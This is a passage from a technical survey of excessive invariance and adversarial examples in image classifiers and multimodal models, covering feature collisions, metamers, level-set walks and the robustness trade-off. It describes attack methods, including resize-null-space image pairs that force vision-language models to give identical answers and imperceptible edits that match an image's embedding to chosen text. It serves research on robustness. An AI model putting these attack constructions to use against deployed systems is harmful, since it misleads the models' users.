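In the table's random-weight rows, an untrained network with orthogonal weights gave almost the same figures at FC7 as the trained one. Sabour and colleagues took this as a sign that the architecture itself may be responsible for the collisions. If so, a near-match at a hidden layer does not prove bad learning, and we can infer little from it about what the network has learned. We have to look at which information the network throws away.

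### Losing information and losing the label

A classifier can safely discard nuisances such as lighting and background, as long as it doesn't also discard evidence about the label.

This is hard to check in an ordinary network because the discarded information is lost, but a reversible network keeps all of it in $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier that read only $z_n$. If $z_n$ held only nuisances, this classifier could have done no better than guessing, but it was more accurate than the classifier that used the logits.

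That result is stronger than it may look. If the second classifier makes fewer errors overall, there must be images that it gets right and the logits get wrong. For those images, the evidence had passed through the whole network intact, and the final step ignored it. One can write the total information about the label y as

$$I(y;z_s,z_n)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s),$$

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards the network for getting label information into $z_s$. It does not penalize label information that is also, or only, in $z_n$, and Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a modified loss that does.

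For most images, both $z_s$ and $z_n$ probably contain information about the class. Predictions from the logits, $z_s$, were correct about 70% of the time, so the logits clearly contain some of it. In a normal photograph the two parts usually indicate the same class. In a mixed image they indicate different classes, and people choose the one indicated by $z_n$, while the classifier is built to use only $z_s$.

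### Are the images too artificial to matter?

These images combine the logits of one image with the content of another, and no camera has ever produced such a combination. One could therefore object that a classifier trained on photographs, and meant to be used on them, cannot reasonably be expected to label anything else correctly.

I think the fairest reply grants part of this.

 

The mixed images show what can happen when a classifier neglects label information. They don't show how often it will fail in use, and their existence doesn't lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The neglect also occurs on natural data, since the classifier that used only $z_n$ worked on the dataset's own images.

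The Gaussian test by Sabour and colleagues addresses a slightly different concern, that such inputs land in an unusual region of the network's internal space where any behaviour is possible. At layer FC7, their representations lie among those of natural images. The altered pictures themselves are still not natural, because they carry a faint pattern of noise that no camera would add.

A more direct answer would be a pair of unaltered photographs that differ in some obvious way but have nearly the same representation. Researchers have found such pairs for CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, and places matching images and captions close together.

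### Photographs that CLIP places together

*Eyes Wide Shut?* introduced the term "CLIP-blind pairs" for pairs of images that look clearly different but have similar CLIP embeddings. According to *un²CLIP* (2025), the two images must be close in CLIP's embedding space and far apart in that of DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The benchmark has 135 pairs, 15 for each of nine kinds of difference, such as the direction an object faces or the number of objects. Each pair comes with two captions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the correct captions.

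Tossing a coin for each image would get 25% of the pairs right. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports 18.5% for one of the larger original CLIP models and 20.0% for its higher-resolution version. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports 12.59%, or 17 pairs, for a smaller one, and warns against reading much into any single category, where one pair changes the score by 6.67 points. The scores are low partly because the benchmark's makers picked pairs on which CLIP was likely to fail. They show that such photographs exist but don't measure how common they are. Both *un²CLIP* and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* report that further training raises the scores.

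Close representations are weaker evidence of excessive invariance than a collision. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels may share so many other features that their representations should be close. For example, two photographs of the same dog, one facing left and the other facing right, are alike in nearly every other way. The important question is whether a classifier can still use the small remaining difference.

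Information that the usual way of reading a model's output misses is often still present in its internal representation, as in the result for $z_n$. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, with a single red sphere added to half of the pictures. Matching the pictures to captions did not reliably pick out the red sphere, but a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings could. *Blinded by Language* found something similar in language models that take images as input, which were 10–15% less accurate at recognizing objects than the vision networks they contain.

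### Feature matching on newer encoders

The search from 2015 still works on transformers, the architecture behind most current models. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) replaced the guide image with text. They altered photographs imperceptibly until each photograph's embedding in ImageBind, a model with a shared space for images and text, matched that of a chosen phrase. They reported success with every text and image they tried. Two unrelated photographs can be matched to the same phrase, which also brings their embeddings close to each other.

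In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medical images. One of their models grades retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, with 81.3% accuracy. They gave each test image the representation of a target image with a different grade, changing no pixel value by more than 0.02. Accuracy fell to between 5% and 6%, and about three quarters of the altered images received the target's grade.

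The paper calls such representations nearly identical, which overstates the match. On average, the representations of the altered retinal images had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target's and 0.34 to the original's. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. The alteration moves the representation most of the way to the target's, but a later layer could still separate the two. Shams and colleagues also relied on the limit on changes to each pixel, rather than on eye doctors' judgement, to ensure that the diagnosis stayed the same.

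### Exact collisions before the first layer

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found exact collisions in an untrained part of vision-language systems. Before an image reaches the network, a program usually shrinks it to a standard size. This step is a linear map, so any change to the image that lies in the map's null space disappears.

When a standard bicubic filter halves the width of an image, each output pixel is a weighted sum of eight neighbouring input pixels, with weights proportional to −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3. Adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 to the middle four pixels changes the output by 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. The next output pixel to the right gives those same four pixels the weights −3, −9, 29 and 111, so it changes by −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. The other output pixels don't change either. Multiplying the pattern by 20 and repeating it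 over several rows produces a mark that is visible in the original image but absent from the resized one.

In one example, the mathematics problem is to count the marks in a picture. One version has three marks and the other has two, so the correct answers differ, but the resized versions are bit-for-bit identical. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to build such pairs for three open models and succeeded every time (15 of 15 attempts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10 of 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 of 20 for VisualPRM-8B). All 147 control attempts failed. For instance, computing patterns with ordinary fractions and then rounding them to whole pixel values left about 1% of the output values unequal.

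When two images produce identical inputs, a model must give both the same answer, or the same distribution of answers if it samples at random. If a yes-or-no question has a different correct answer for each image, the model's average accuracy over the pair is exactly one half. Reasoning for longer or processing the same resized image again cannot change this. If the inputs differ even slightly, some classifier could in principle separate them, so Cakiroglu and colleagues accept only exact equality as proof.

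The construction depends on the filter and on how much the image shrinks. Of 20 configurations with bicubic filters, the construction was possible in 17, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. With a Lanczos filter that halves the image, it would require changing some pixel by at least 63,150, but the largest possible change is 255. Photographs are also rarely a suitable size, so the researchers resized 200 benchmark images and obtained 48 pairs, of which only 8 had clearly legible marks. The construction does not work on systems that process images at their original resolution.

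## How far a network's constant predictions extend, and what robust training does to them

A network treats two images alike when their representations match, but it may treat the images between them differently. A goose and a doctored picture of a dog could both get the label "goose" while lying in separate regions of image space, or one continuous region could contain both. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for these continuous regions in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, then in adversarially trained ones.

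### A walk that keeps the label

A level set contains all the images to which a network gives the same probability for a chosen class. A path stays in the level set only if it runs at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which that probability changes fastest. An ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so this leaves 150,527 independent directions.

The search method, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source photograph, say a goose, and heads for a target photograph, say a Scottish terrier. Let x be the current image, $x_t$ the target, and g the gradient of the loss for the class "goose". Each step computes

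$$d=x_t-x,\qquad d_\perp=d-\frac{g\cdot d}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

and moves the image by 1% of $d_\perp$. Because level sets curve, even a short straight step drifts off them. A small correction, at most 0.002 per colour value, therefore moves the image against g, which restores confidence in "goose". The search takes up to 400 steps and stops early if confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value.

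For a two-pixel image with d = (0.5, 0.1) and g = (1, 1), the part of d along g is (0.3, 0.3). Removing it leaves $d_\perp$ = (0.2, −0.2), which is a little more than half as long as d. In an image with 150,528 values, removing one direction usually shortens d far less.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the search on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five random targets from other classes. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images looked like their targets, but the network still gave them the source photograph's label with high confidence. The root-mean-square error (RMSE, the typical difference per colour value) between the final images and their targets was 0.008, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

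Having to keep the label the same hardly slowed the walk. In a separate test on 500 images, the RMSE was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.008 after 400. This is close to the rate of an unconstrained walk that closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step, which would shrink the gap by a factor of 2.7 every hundred steps.

Such an image is an invariance example of the goose if we set no limit on the size of the change. It is also a sensitivity example of the terrier, because it is a slightly altered terrier that the network classifies as a goose. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.046, about three times the usual ImageNet radius, but the images are the same kind of example as the faintly altered photographs of 2013. Without the correction step, the walks ended at an average RMSE of 0.093 from the target, while a correction of only 0.0002 brought this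 down to 0.007. The network therefore evidently responds to some of the difference between a goose and a terrier, and a faint adversarial pattern is needed to keep the label at goose as the picture changes.

### What lies between the two images

The new finding is that the standard ResNet-50's confidence in the source's class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source to the final image. An ordinary targeted attack produces the same kind of endpoint, a picture that looks like a terrier and gets the label "goose". But when Balasubramanian and colleagues drew lines from such pictures to real photographs of the attack's target class, the median confidence over 1,000 pairs fell to nearly zero between the ends.

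They describe the region around each source as star-like, with the source at the centre and a limb reaching towards each target. Since almost any target worked, they suggest there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes. If so, training the network to separate geese from terriers would remove only a few limbs. Training directly against the search would also be slow, because its 400 steps take about four times as long as a standard 100-step attack.

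The lines are limited evidence about errors, for two reasons. First, the search averages its corrections over successive steps, and the researchers attribute the frequent straight-line connections between the final images and the source to this smoothing. The result therefore shows that connected images exist for almost any pair of photographs, not that adversarial examples in general are connected. Second, an image halfway along the line looks like a double exposure of a goose and a dog. People might well give it no single label, in which case "goose" is not a mistake there. The clear mistakes are near the far end, and extending the line slightly beyond the final image makes confidence in "goose" collapse.

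### Triangles, with and without adversarial training

Because a line can run through a very thin region, Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured the region's width. They took triangles with the source image at one corner and two of its final images at the others, and averaged the network's confidence in the source's class over 66 points in each triangle. They compared standard networks with versions that others had adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

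| Network | RMSE from target | Confidence on source | Average on lines | Average on triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For ResNet-50, adversarial training extended the high-confidence region across most of the space between the limbs, far outside the ball used in training. The researchers concluded that adversarial training makes undersensitivity worse. The DeiT-S results don't support this, since its average confidence over the triangles fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Because robust networks are less confident in general, one might divide each triangle average by the confidence on the source image. This ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.94 for ResNet-50 but only changes from 0.80 to 0.78 for DeiT-S.

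The comparison also has a confounder, because the triangle average depends on how close the walk gets to its targets, and the walks on robust networks stopped further away. Walks cut short on the standard ResNet-50 gave a triangle average of 0.70 at an RMSE of 0.052 and 0.61 at an RMSE of 0.019. At the robust network's distance of 0.029, the average would fall between these values, so distance explains perhaps a third of the rise from 0.56 to 0.83, and the rest appears to be real. For DeiT-S, the greater distance would tend to raise the average, which makes the observed fall harder to dismiss.

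The distances are evidence in favour of robust training. In the robust networks' final images, the largest change to a colour value averaged 0.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.82 for DeiT-S, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The DeiT-S images still looked much more like the target, but they contained visible traces of the source. These networks needed more of the goose in the picture to keep classifying it as "goose".

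Results on CIFAR-10 were also mixed. The triangle average was 0.86 for a standard network and 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79 for three robust ones. The robust networks' final images were five to six times as far from their targets as the standard network's.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off. For a linear map with a large ratio between its largest and smallest singular values, reducing the largest to about 1 must leave the smallest close to zero. This holds if the ratio stays fixed, but robust training could also lower the ratio by reducing only the largest singular value.

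### Representations of robust networks

Adversarial training looks better in studies of internal layers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) repeated the feature-matching search on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained in an ℓ2 ball. They matched features at the last layer before the class scores and used a version of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine broad categories, such as "dog" and "bird".

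With the standard network, the image still looked like the source even when the search could change it without limit. With the robust network, it ended up looking like the target, whichever image the search started from. The same happened when the target came from a class absent from the training data, and when the search started from noise.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source image. With a small limit, the search came close to the target's representation on the standard network but not on the robust one, which needed a limit much larger than the radius used in training. If a robust network's representation simply changed less in response to any change in the image, that could explain the greater distance, but not why the search ends at an image that resembles the target. However, the evidence for this resemblance is mostly a set of example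 images, and the paper didn't test whether people could name what was in them.

### Asking people what they see

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural photograph. They kept the resulting image, called a model metamer, only if the match was far better than chance on three measures and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6% of the time.

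For all ten standard image networks, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages and were close to guessing at the last stages. Neither training without labels nor training that reduces a network's reliance on texture solved the problem. Listeners also couldn't identify the word in metamers from the late stages of speech networks.

Many late-stage metamers look like noise, so they aren't invariance examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them. They still show excessive invariance in a broader sense, because the network confidently labels images in which people see no object.

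In tests with 20 people per network design, metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks were significantly more recognizable than those from standard networks of the same design. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. For speech, training with adversarial changes to the sound wave made metamers more recognizable in four of five cases. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images or sounds in every network.

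More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and metamer recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Feather and colleagues compared two AlexNet variants that were about equally robust without adversarial training, and one had much more recognizable metamers than the other.

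Their explanation compares two sets of images. The first contains every image that people can't tell apart from a given photograph of a dog, and a robust network should label all of these "dog". The second contains the photograph's metamers, which are the images that the network represents in the same way as the photograph. Robustness doesn't require people to see a dog in all of these, so adversarial training wasn't guaranteed to help with metamers, and why it does is still unclear.

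Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers too, which suggests that each network has some invariances that the others don't share. They recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, so adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) followed up this idea by matching one image to several networks in turn. If the networks' blind spots differ, few images can exploit all of them at once. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognizable, but those made from a group of four standard convolutional networks were recognizable, as were those from a group of three robust ones. Robust transformers were an exception, because their metamers looked natural but scored poorly for recognizability. The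 study assessed the images with other networks and image-quality measures, not human viewers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to design and training only partly reduce excessive invariance in networks that process graphs instead of images.

All these studies start from a network's invariances and test whether people share them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) started from human perception instead, adjusting photographs during the experiment to find the largest changes that people failed to notice. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplied the directions of change. People were less sensitive to changes in texture statistics from its early layers than from its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision worse at the early stages. The early layers respond to differences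 that people overlook, which is the opposite kind of mismatch from the one in the metamer results, so the two findings need not conflict.

### Does the distinction between layers and decisions settle it?

So robust training appears to improve the internal layers, but on MNIST it produced classifiers whose predictions stayed the same when human labels changed. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish agreement at an internal layer, after a change of any size, from an unchanged decision inside the ball, and this distinction could reconcile the results.

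A network can give two images the same label without giving them the same representation. Suppose that one number in its last hidden layer runs from 0 for a clear 3 to 10 for a clear 5, and that the label flips at the midpoint. If altering a 3 so that people read it as a 5 moves this number from 0 to 4, the representation changes considerably but the label stays the same. A search for matching representations would miss this error. Adversarial training penalizes the network for changing its output within the perturbation ball around each training image, and the network can meet this requirement without making the representations identical.

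The distinction doesn't fully explain the evidence, though. If adversarial training improved a network's layers but made its decisions worse, the benefit should disappear at the output, and it doesn't. Feather and colleagues compared robustness with recognizability using metamers from the final stage, and those from adversarially trained networks were more recognizable there too. These metamers match all the class scores, though, which is stricter than matching only the winning class.

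*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test. Its search makes an image as different as it can from a reference image while keeping the score for one class, such as "cup", close to its value for the reference. It measures the difference in pixels, at a middle layer or at a late layer. Another class could in principle overtake "cup", so the search nearly fixes the decision but doesn't guarantee it. When the difference was measured in pixels, the images were a Euclidean distance of about 280 from the reference, nearly a hundred times the robust network's training radius of 3.

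Twenty-five people saw the images for a twentieth of a second each and chose among 12 categories. They recognized the robust network's images far more often than the standard network's, although the gap narrowed at deeper layers. Tausani and colleagues also gave the images, along with metamers of the same photographs, to six other adversarially trained networks, whose answers on the stretched images followed people's closely. The networks chose the right category this often:

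| How the search made the images | From standard ResNet-50 | From robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Metamer, late layer | 12% | 99% |
| Stretched in pixels | 22% | 94% |
| Stretched at a middle layer | 26% | 86% |
| Stretched at a late layer | 64% | 89% |

At late layers, the robust network's lead is 87 percentage points with metamers but 25 in the search by Tausani and colleagues. They point out that metamers stay close to the reference at the layer in question, while their search goes to the edge of what the network tolerates. Metamers alone would therefore make it look as if robust training had almost solved the problem at these layers. The drop in the lead may be specific to training in an ℓ2 ball. For a ResNet-50 trained in an ℓ∞ ball, other ℓ∞-trained networks recognized the images as well or better when the stretching took place at deeper layers.

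These results concern something close to the final decision, and they still favour robust training. They differ from the MNIST attacks in where the search goes. Neither metamers nor stretched images aim at another class, so they show a network's invariances when the search is not steered towards an error. The MNIST attacks search for a different digit inside the ball, where the network was trained not to change its answer. Level Set Traversal also aims at another class, but its paths run mostly outside the ball, where training does not explicitly constrain the answer. Its mixed results, with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S moving in opposite directions, fit that intermediate position.

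## The argument that no fixed radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no norm-ball radius can prevent both kinds of error. If the radius is small, some harmless changes fall outside the ball, and the classifier may respond to them. If it is large, the ball includes images with a different correct label, and a classifier that gives the same label throughout the ball misclassifies those images. They start by defining a distance that would avoid this problem.

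### Distances that agree with the oracle

A distance d is aligned with the oracle if, from any image, every image with the same label is nearer than every image with a different label. For all images x, x₁ and x₂,

$$O(x_1)=O(x)\ \text{and}\ O(x_2)\neq O(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2).$$

Alignment is a strong requirement. For any given image of a 3, every other image of a 3, however sloppy and wherever the digit sits in the frame, must be closer to it than any image of a 5. A single counterexample makes the distance misaligned.

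Counterexamples are easy to find for the ℓp distances. Brightening every pixel of a 28×28 image of a 3 by 0.2 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, but the image still shows a 3. Changing 20 pixels by 1, the full range of the scale, moves the image only √20, or about 4.5, and can be enough to turn the 3 into a 5.

The ℓ∞ distance orders those two changes correctly, because brightening has size 0.2 and switching a pixel from black to white has size 1. It orders others incorrectly. Sliding a black-and-white 3 sideways has size 1, because some pixels switch completely. Redrawing the same 3 as a pale but legible 5, with intensity 0.6 on a background of 0.4, changes no pixel by more than 0.6.

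| Change to a black-and-white 3 | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | People read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.2 | 784 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Slide it sideways, switching 100 pixels | 100 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Switch 20 well-chosen pixels | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | possibly 5 |
| Redraw it as a pale 5 on grey | 784 | over 11 | 0.6 | 5 |

The brightening row is calculated as if white pixels could get brighter, which they can't. Even with this limit, brightening is the larger Euclidean change as long as more than 500 pixels can get brighter.

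Unaltered digits of different classes can be just as close. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance. In the same comparison, some digits of different classes are closer together under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow concluded that some norms are better than others for copying an image's label to nearby images, and that most work had settled on ℓ∞.

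Tramèr and colleagues show the same misalignment in photographs. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of size 22. They report that random noise of the same sizes was imperceptible. A change of size 19 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a standard input alters each value by about 0.05. A change of the same size that alters each value by 0.3 covers a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels, which is large enough to contain a small bird. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any dataset that contains small objects.

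### A radius below or above ε*(x)

The threshold in the argument is ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label. Let x₂ be an image at that distance from x with a different valid label, and let x₁ be an image with the same label as x but further from x than x₂ is. For the 3 in the example, ε*(x) is at most 4.5 in Euclidean distance. The brightened 3 is 5.6 away, so it can serve as x₁.

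If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains no invariance examples, but x₁ is outside it. The robust error at x therefore doesn't depend on f(x₁), so a classifier can be perfectly robust around the 3 and still classify the brightened version as an 8.

If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, and a classifier that is right about x and constant throughout the ball gets x₂ wrong. (Tramèr and colleagues group a radius of exactly ε*(x) with the small ones, but their ball includes its boundary, so x₂ is already in it.)

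Every classifier that meets the requirement at a large radius makes an error, but one that meets it at a small radius might still handle brightness correctly, for instance because its training images varied in brightness. So meeting the requirement at a fixed radius doesn't guarantee that a classifier avoids both errors, but the argument doesn't prove that every classifier makes one of them. At a Euclidean radius of 5, both problems occur, because the image of the 5 is inside the ball and the brightened 3 is outside it.

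*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only a constant classifier can give a constant answer in a ball around every possible image. A chain of small steps leads from any 3 to any 5, and the label would have to stay the same at each step. Requiring a constant answer around every possible image, and not just around the images in the dataset, is therefore not a workable way to protect x₁.

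Even a radius well below ε*(x) can be too large. The 7 and the 9 that are 3.21 apart have overlapping balls at any radius above about 1.6, so no classifier can label every image in one ball "7" and every image in the other "9". The Euclidean radius of 2 in one of the MNIST models that Tramèr and colleagues tested is too large for this pair. If the images in the overlap show no clear digit, the conflict lowers robust accuracy without producing an invariance example.

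Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that, for some data, a radius only slightly too large makes the best classifier under the robust objective disagree with the most accurate one on half of the data. For example, if half the data lies at 0 with label A and half at 1 with label B, a threshold at 0.5 has perfect accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at a radius of 0.49. At a radius of 0.51, the balls around the two points overlap, so robust accuracy cannot exceed one half, and a classifier that always predicts A reaches that limit.

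### Why an aligned distance amounts to a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance, a natural response to this problem, is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere.

Suppose a distance for digits is aligned. A classifier could store ten images, one of each digit, and give each new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image shows a 3, only the stored 3 shares its label, so by the definition of alignment the stored 3 is nearest. The same reasoning applies to every digit, so this classifier labels every digit correctly.

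Suppose f is a perfect classifier. Let the distance between two images be 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Because f is always right, every image with the same true label as x is at distance 0 from x and every other image is at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

Alignment alone doesn't guarantee that one radius will suit every image. For example, an aligned distance could place some 3s at distance 1 from some 5s, some 8s at distance 5 from each other, and all other digits more than 5 from every 8. A ball that covers all the 8s would need a radius of at least 5, but one that keeps 3s apart from 5s would need a radius below 1. The distance built from a perfect classifier avoids this problem because a radius of one half works for every image, but anyone who already has that classifier doesn't need the ball.

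A distance can be badly misaligned and still have a safe radius, because the lemma concerns the ordering of all images, near and far. In the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, opposite points on the inner sphere are 2 apart but the outer sphere is only 0.3 away, so Euclidean distance is misaligned. Even so, no ball of radius below 0.3 around a point on either sphere reaches the other sphere. A classifier that compares a point's length with 1.15 classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and it is also correct and constant in every ball of radius below 0.15 around those points.

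The lemma also gives no reason to think that a *locally* sound distance is hard to build. Its proof compares a new image with ten stored ones that may look nothing like it, so a distance that is reliable only close to each image wouldn't provide a perfect classifier. Ruling out such a distance would take evidence about small neighbourhoods of real images, so how large a ball is safe for a given dataset is an empirical question.

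### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Classification itself does not force a choice between the two errors. A classifier that matches the oracle on every labelled image makes neither, at any radius and under any norm. The usual robust error can still penalize this classifier, because it counts the correct answer on x₂ as a failure. Tramèr and colleagues call the trade-off "fundamental" in their title, but they trace it to the mismatch between simple notions of robustness and human perception. Their account therefore supports the narrower reading that the trade-off comes from how robustness is defined.

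Suggala, Prasad and colleagues had already made a similar complaint in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), where they called the trade-off between robustness and accuracy an illusion created by the usual definition of adversarial error. Under their definition, a change is adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the altered image the same label as before. They prove that if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, minimizing any weighted sum of ordinary error and this adversarial error yields a classifier that is also as accurate as possible.

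They also showed that the usual definition doesn't reduce accuracy if at least one rule with the highest possible accuracy assigns the same label throughout the ball around practically every data point. If no such rule exists, a large enough weight on robustness always reduces accuracy. They checked this on points spread over two squares whose facing edges are 2 apart, with 30% of the labels flipped at random, which makes 30% the lowest possible error rate. Linear classifiers achieved that rate at every ℓ∞ radius up to 1, half the gap, and could do worse at larger radii.

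Their definition removes the penalty for a correct answer on x₂ but adds none for a wrong one. A classifier that labels the altered 5 as a 3 makes no adversarial error under this definition, because a change that alters the reference label doesn't count. If such images never occur in the data, the classifier can be optimal under the definition and still be excessively invariant.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, close the gap by comparing the output on each altered image with the correct label probabilities for that altered image. Under the usual robust error, they observe, the true label probabilities are not an optimally robust model of themselves. Under their replacement they are. Like the exact-in-the-ball risk, the replacement needs labels that no dataset contains, but it is possible to bound it. Let R be the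 usual robust error, R′ the corrected one, and C the largest change in the true label within the ball, averaged over the data. If a proper distance measures all three,

$$|R-C|\;\le\;R'\;\le\;R+C.$$

With fixed labels, this follows from counting. Suppose a classifier gives the test label throughout the ball for 87 of 100 images, so R is 13%. Suppose also that the balls around 20 of the 100 contain an image with a different valid label, so C is 20%. Since 87 and 20 add up to 107, at least 7 images must belong to both groups, and the classifier makes an invariance error near each of them.

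The inequality also indicates when the usual objective stops being useful. While R is well above C, lowering R lowers the upper bound on the corrected error, but once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound. Pang and colleagues observed this in a one-dimensional toy problem where C was about 0.12. The corrected error fell for roughly the first hundred training steps, then began to rise while the usual error kept falling.

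So the trade-off applies to an objective that has a fixed radius and copies the original label, and a better objective would avoid it. Even so, a nearly perfect classifier might not be safe. Diochnos and colleagues scored classifiers against the true label of the altered input, using uniformly random strings of n bits as inputs. For any classification problem on such strings, and any classifier that errs on 1% of them, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits (117 when n is 10,000) can cause an error on half of all inputs. In this setting, even a small remaining disagreement with the oracle leaves most inputs close to a mistake. The result doesn't cover images, whose distribution is far from uniform.

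The flawed objective is still standard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy by whether a network gives the original label throughout an ℓp ball, with no condition on the altered image's correct label. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which studies a network that evaluates medical scans, states the assumption explicitly. It bounds the size of a change, notes that many applications also require people not to notice it, and says this ensures that the change "does not alter the perceptual or semantic content of the input". That is reasonable if a reader of the scans can't see the change, but a numerical bound doesn't establish this. A footnote in *The Fourth Quadrant* describes label preservation as an informal condition in ordinary classification.

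### Radii that vary from image to image

If one radius is too large for some images and too small for others, one response is to give each image its own. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) assign each data point x the region of all inputs nearer to x than to any point of the opposite class, so the regions are larger where the classes are farther apart. The corresponding classifier gives any input outside the data distribution the label of the nearest point in it.

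Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier stays constant throughout the regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every point. With enough data, a nearest-neighbour vote approaches this classifier if the number of voters grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) uses a similar idea to avoid the conflict between overlapping balls.

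Chowdhury and Urner let the radius of the ball vary with x. Ideally, a classifier should be constant on the largest ball around x on which the most accurate classifier is constant. That classifier is unknown, so in practice they set the radius to a fraction of the distance from x to the nearest training example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels never overlap.

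A ball with its own radius answers only part of the original argument. It can stop short of x₂ and so avoid the forced error, but it still leaves out the brightened 3, because that image is further away than the 5. A region that isn't a ball can include the brightened 3 and still exclude the 5. The brightened 3 is 5.6 from the original 3 and about 7 from the 5 (if half of the 20 altered pixels went from black to white and half the other way), so it falls in the region of the 3, as it should.

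This works only if the labelled data includes the 5, and MNIST doesn't contain it. Suppose the nearest real digit of another class is 9 away from the 3. Half of that distance gives a radius of 4.5, which is just large enough for the ball to include the 5 that differs in 20 pixels. Distances within a dataset measure how far apart the sampled examples of different classes are, which can be much further than ε*(x).

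### Distances learned from networks

The other reply is to keep a single radius and replace the norm. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network, rescales the activations at each layer, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets of rescaled activations. In a study with online workers, LPIPS tracked how visible people found seven kinds of alteration, including recolouring and small spatial distortions.

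Training on worst-case images within an LPIPS ball protected against more kinds of change than training within a norm ball did. On 100 ImageNet classes, the LPIPS-trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of five types of attack, none of which was used in its training. The figure was 12.3% for a network trained within an ℓ2 ball and 0.5% for one trained within an ℓ∞ ball. A ball that fits human perception more closely evidently excludes fewer harmless changes.

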